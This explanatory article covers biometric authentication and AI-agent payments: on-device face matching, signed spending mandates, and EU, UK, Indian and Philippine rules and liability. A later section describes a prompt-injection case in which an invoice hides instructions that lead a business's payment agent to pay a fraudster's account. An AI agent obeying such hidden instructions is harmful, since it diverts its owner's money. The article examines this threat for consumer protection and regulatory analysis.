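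EU data protection law puts biometric data that identifies a person in a special category. A firm needs explicit consent or another listed ground to process it, and since consent must be free, a bank that relies on consent has to offer another way to authenticate. Article 80 of the Payment Services Regulation gives payment firms their own ground for processing such data, so far as necessary to provide payment services and meet their duties, provided that they limit re-use, pseudonymise or encrypt the data, train staff, and record who has access. The necessity condition could make central databases hard to justify, because a customer can object that the bank could have left the template on the phone. India's 2023 data protection act has no special category, so it protects a face template roughly as much as an email address.

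### Matching on the phone instead

A phone can confirm a customer without the bank ever holding a face. The usual design, which an industry standard called FIDO sets out and Circular 1213 gives as an example of passwordless authentication, works like this:

1. When the customer registers, the phone creates a pair of keys. It keeps the secret key in protected hardware and sends the bank the public one.
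2. To log in or pay, the customer shows the phone their face. The phone compares it with a template that never leaves the device.
3. If the face matches, the phone uses the secret key to sign a random number from the bank.
4. The bank checks the signature with the public key.

When the customer's phone does the face check, a thief who steals the bank's whole database gets public keys, which cannot be used to sign anything. However, the bank no longer knows whose face the phone accepted.

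| | Matching on the phone | Matching at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank stores | A public key | A template of the customer's face |
| What a database thief gains | Nothing that approves a payment | Templates, and perhaps usable faces |
| Who can pass | Anyone enrolled on the phone | Only the person the bank enrolled, barring errors |
| Thief with the phone and its passcode | May get through | Still has to beat the face check |
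| Customer with a new phone | Needs a separate identity check | Can use the same template |

The stolen-passcode row describes a real crime. In February 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that thieves in American bars were watching people type their iPhone passcodes, stealing the phones and getting into the owners' financial apps. In January 2024 Apple responded with an optional setting that, when the phone is away from familiar places, requires a face or fingerprint for sensitive actions and delays some changes by an hour. Banks can also protect their own apps, because iOS and Android both let an app cancel its key whenever somebody enrols a new face or fingerprint.

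Payment firms that rely on customers' phones for authentication also depend on the phone makers. Article 88a of the EU regulation requires manufacturers to give payment firms access to the necessary hardware and software features on fair terms. Article 87 requires an outsourcing agreement with any technical provider that both supplies and verifies the authentication factors. How far Article 87 applies to phone makers may depend on standards that the EBA still has to write.

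A bank can use different arrangements for different tasks. The phone's key is good enough for ordinary payments. The greater danger comes when a customer registers a new phone. The bank can then compare the customer's live face with the signed photograph on an identity document's chip and delete both images afterwards. This provides most of the protection of server-side matching without the bank keeping a biometric database. For customers who have a chip document, it is a better design than the Philippine draft, but it does not help those who lack one.

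### How a signed mandate works

AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can make payments without a person at the screen. Circular 1213 requires Philippine banks to prohibit "unauthorized scripts or automation tools", such as software that drives a web browser, and to detect them through behaviour, speed limits and bot detection. An agent that logs in with its owner's password looks much like the malware this rule targets. Because the rule covers only "unauthorized" tools, a bank can still let an agent in by a route it has approved. The circular already requires banks to let customers view and revoke the access of outside apps.

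The main proposal for such a route is a signed mandate. Suppose Anna wants an agent to buy her a pair of shoes.

1. Anna's phone displays the limits: no more than €150, from any of three named shops, by Friday. She approves them with her face, and the phone signs the limits together with the agent's public key.
2. The agent finds a pair for €130, signs the order with its own key, and sends the bank the order and the mandate.
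3. The bank checks both signatures. If anybody has raised the limit, or another agent has copied the mandate, the check fails.
4. The bank checks that the price plus anything the agent has already spent is at most €150, that the shop is on the list, that Friday has not passed, and that Anna has not cancelled.

A mandate sets a maximum amount and a list of allowed payees, instead of the exact amount and payee that dynamic linking requires. If a fraudster gets the agent to send €2,000 to a mule account, step 4 blocks the payment. Wider limits make an agent more useful but weaken this protection. If Anna had allowed any shop, a fake one charging €130 would pass every check.

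Fake shops already reach people through AI. The British shoe brand Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and fraudsters copied its closed website. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (2026), a commentary by Arzu Abbasova for the British security think tank, reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found some of the copies in ChatGPT's answers to shopping queries. Those customers still had to decide whether to pay, whereas an AI agent with a loose mandate would have made that decision for them.

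### Agent payments in 2026

Payment companies began building for agents in 2025. In April, Visa and Mastercard both announced programmes that give an agent a token in place of the customer's card number. In September, Google published a protocol in which the customer signs mandates much like Anna's. India's instant payment system, UPI, already allowed similar delegation between people. Since 2024, an account holder has been able to let a relative pay from the account up to a monthly limit. In October 2025, UPI's operator started a pilot with OpenAI and the payment company Razorpay to let people pay through ChatGPT.

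A mandate protects a customer only if the bank can read it. In November 2026 a panel at the annual conference of The Clearing House, an American bank-owned payments company, discussed how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated to AI agents. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Without the limits, the bank cannot carry out step 4 itself and has to trust whoever did.

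EU law leaves little room for Anna's mandate. Article 85 of the regulation still requires a remote payment order to carry a link to "a specific amount and a specific payee", and €150 at any of three shops does not meet that requirement. The agent would have to ask for her approval at the checkout. Some developers hope to treat the purchase as a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT), the category that lets a subscription service charge a card without the customer present. Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, rejects this because a customer who tells an agent to buy something has triggered the payment. He adds that the law requires the mandate to go to the merchant, whereas Anna's goes to her agent. He thinks a standing mandate to the shop itself would work, with strong authentication when the customer sets it up.

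The EBA could change this without new legislation. It has to draft exemptions from strong authentication using criteria that include the level of risk, the amount and whether the payer is a consumer. An exemption for small payments under a signed and capped mandate would seem to fit these criteria. The EBA must also stay neutral between technologies, so the exemption would have to describe the mandate rather than the agent, which is probably the better rule.

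British regulators have published the most about AI agents. In March the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, promised to consider whether agent payments need new or changed regulation. Payment Expert (2026) called this a notable step beyond the FCA's usual practice of applying existing rules. By October the FCA was planning a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). On 30 October the FCA and the competition, data protection and communications regulators issued a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents.

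The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed in late November and addresses technology companies and social media platforms as well as banks. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) summarises it. Firms should work out how to tell that they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liability they take on if they do. The regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible even when another company built the AI. A business that needs a licence still needs one if it calls itself a technology provider, although Parliament, not the FCA, decides which businesses need one.

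These are mostly questions for firms to answer, and the FCA has not answered them. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks Britain is well placed for agent payments because licensed payment initiation firms already start payments from customers' bank accounts with the customers' explicit consent. It also sees a tension, since anyone responsible for agent payments needs control over a system sold on its ability to act alone. An official quoted by Pinsent Masons, another law firm, doubted that a human could realistically approve every action.

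### When a fraudster manipulates the agent

Abbasova gives the example of a very small business whose AI agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice containing hidden instructions to use new bank details, a technique called prompt injection. The agent makes the payment without the owner seeing it or anyone stealing a password.

British law offers two routes to a refund, and it is unclear whether this case qualifies for either. A bank must refund an unauthorised payment, but the law lets a payer consent in advance, and this owner told the agent to pay invoices. The bank can argue that the payment was authorised, and the owner can reply that permission to pay suppliers did not extend to a stranger's account. The other route is the refund scheme for authorised push payment fraud, which covers businesses this small. It requires the fraudster to "manipulate, deceive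 or persuade a consumer", and here the fraudster manipulated software. A court could treat deceiving the agent as deceiving its owner, since the agent acts on the owner's behalf, but the rules leave this unclear.

In the EU, the new refund for bank impersonation would not cover the same payment, because nobody posed as the bank. The customer seems to have a better chance under the duty to monitor transactions. A bank must refund the payment if it cannot prove that both banks monitored it, whether the criminal fooled a person or a program. In India, if the agent paid without a second factor and no exemption applied, the payment would have broken the authentication rules and the customer's bank would owe full compensation.

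In the Philippines, a bank should detect and block an agent that logs in with its owner's password. If the bank didn't, the owner could argue that the safeguards on which restitution depends had failed. The bank would answer that the owner had given away a password, which the circular tells customers not to do.

A mandate would simplify many of these disputes. The customer never agreed to a payment outside its limits, so the bank should refund it without asking how the fraudster reached the agent. Disputes over payments inside the limits are harder to settle. The customer chose the limits, which cap the loss, but the company that built the agent was probably best placed to stop it from following instructions hidden in an invoice. None of the payment rules above makes that company pay. Addleshaw Goddard's account of the review the FCA commissioned on AI in retail finance raises the related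 worry that consumers may not know whether the firm, the model provider, the platform or their own agent is responsible.

Banks, meanwhile, are setting out in their terms who is liable for payments made by agents. Abbasova notes that Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, warned customers in October about "rogue agents" and a transfer of liability. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026), published on 7 December, reports that regulators are examining whether lenders' liability policies on agents are unfair. If a bank may treat every payment by an agent as the customer's own, it has little reason to ask for a mandate or check what it allows.
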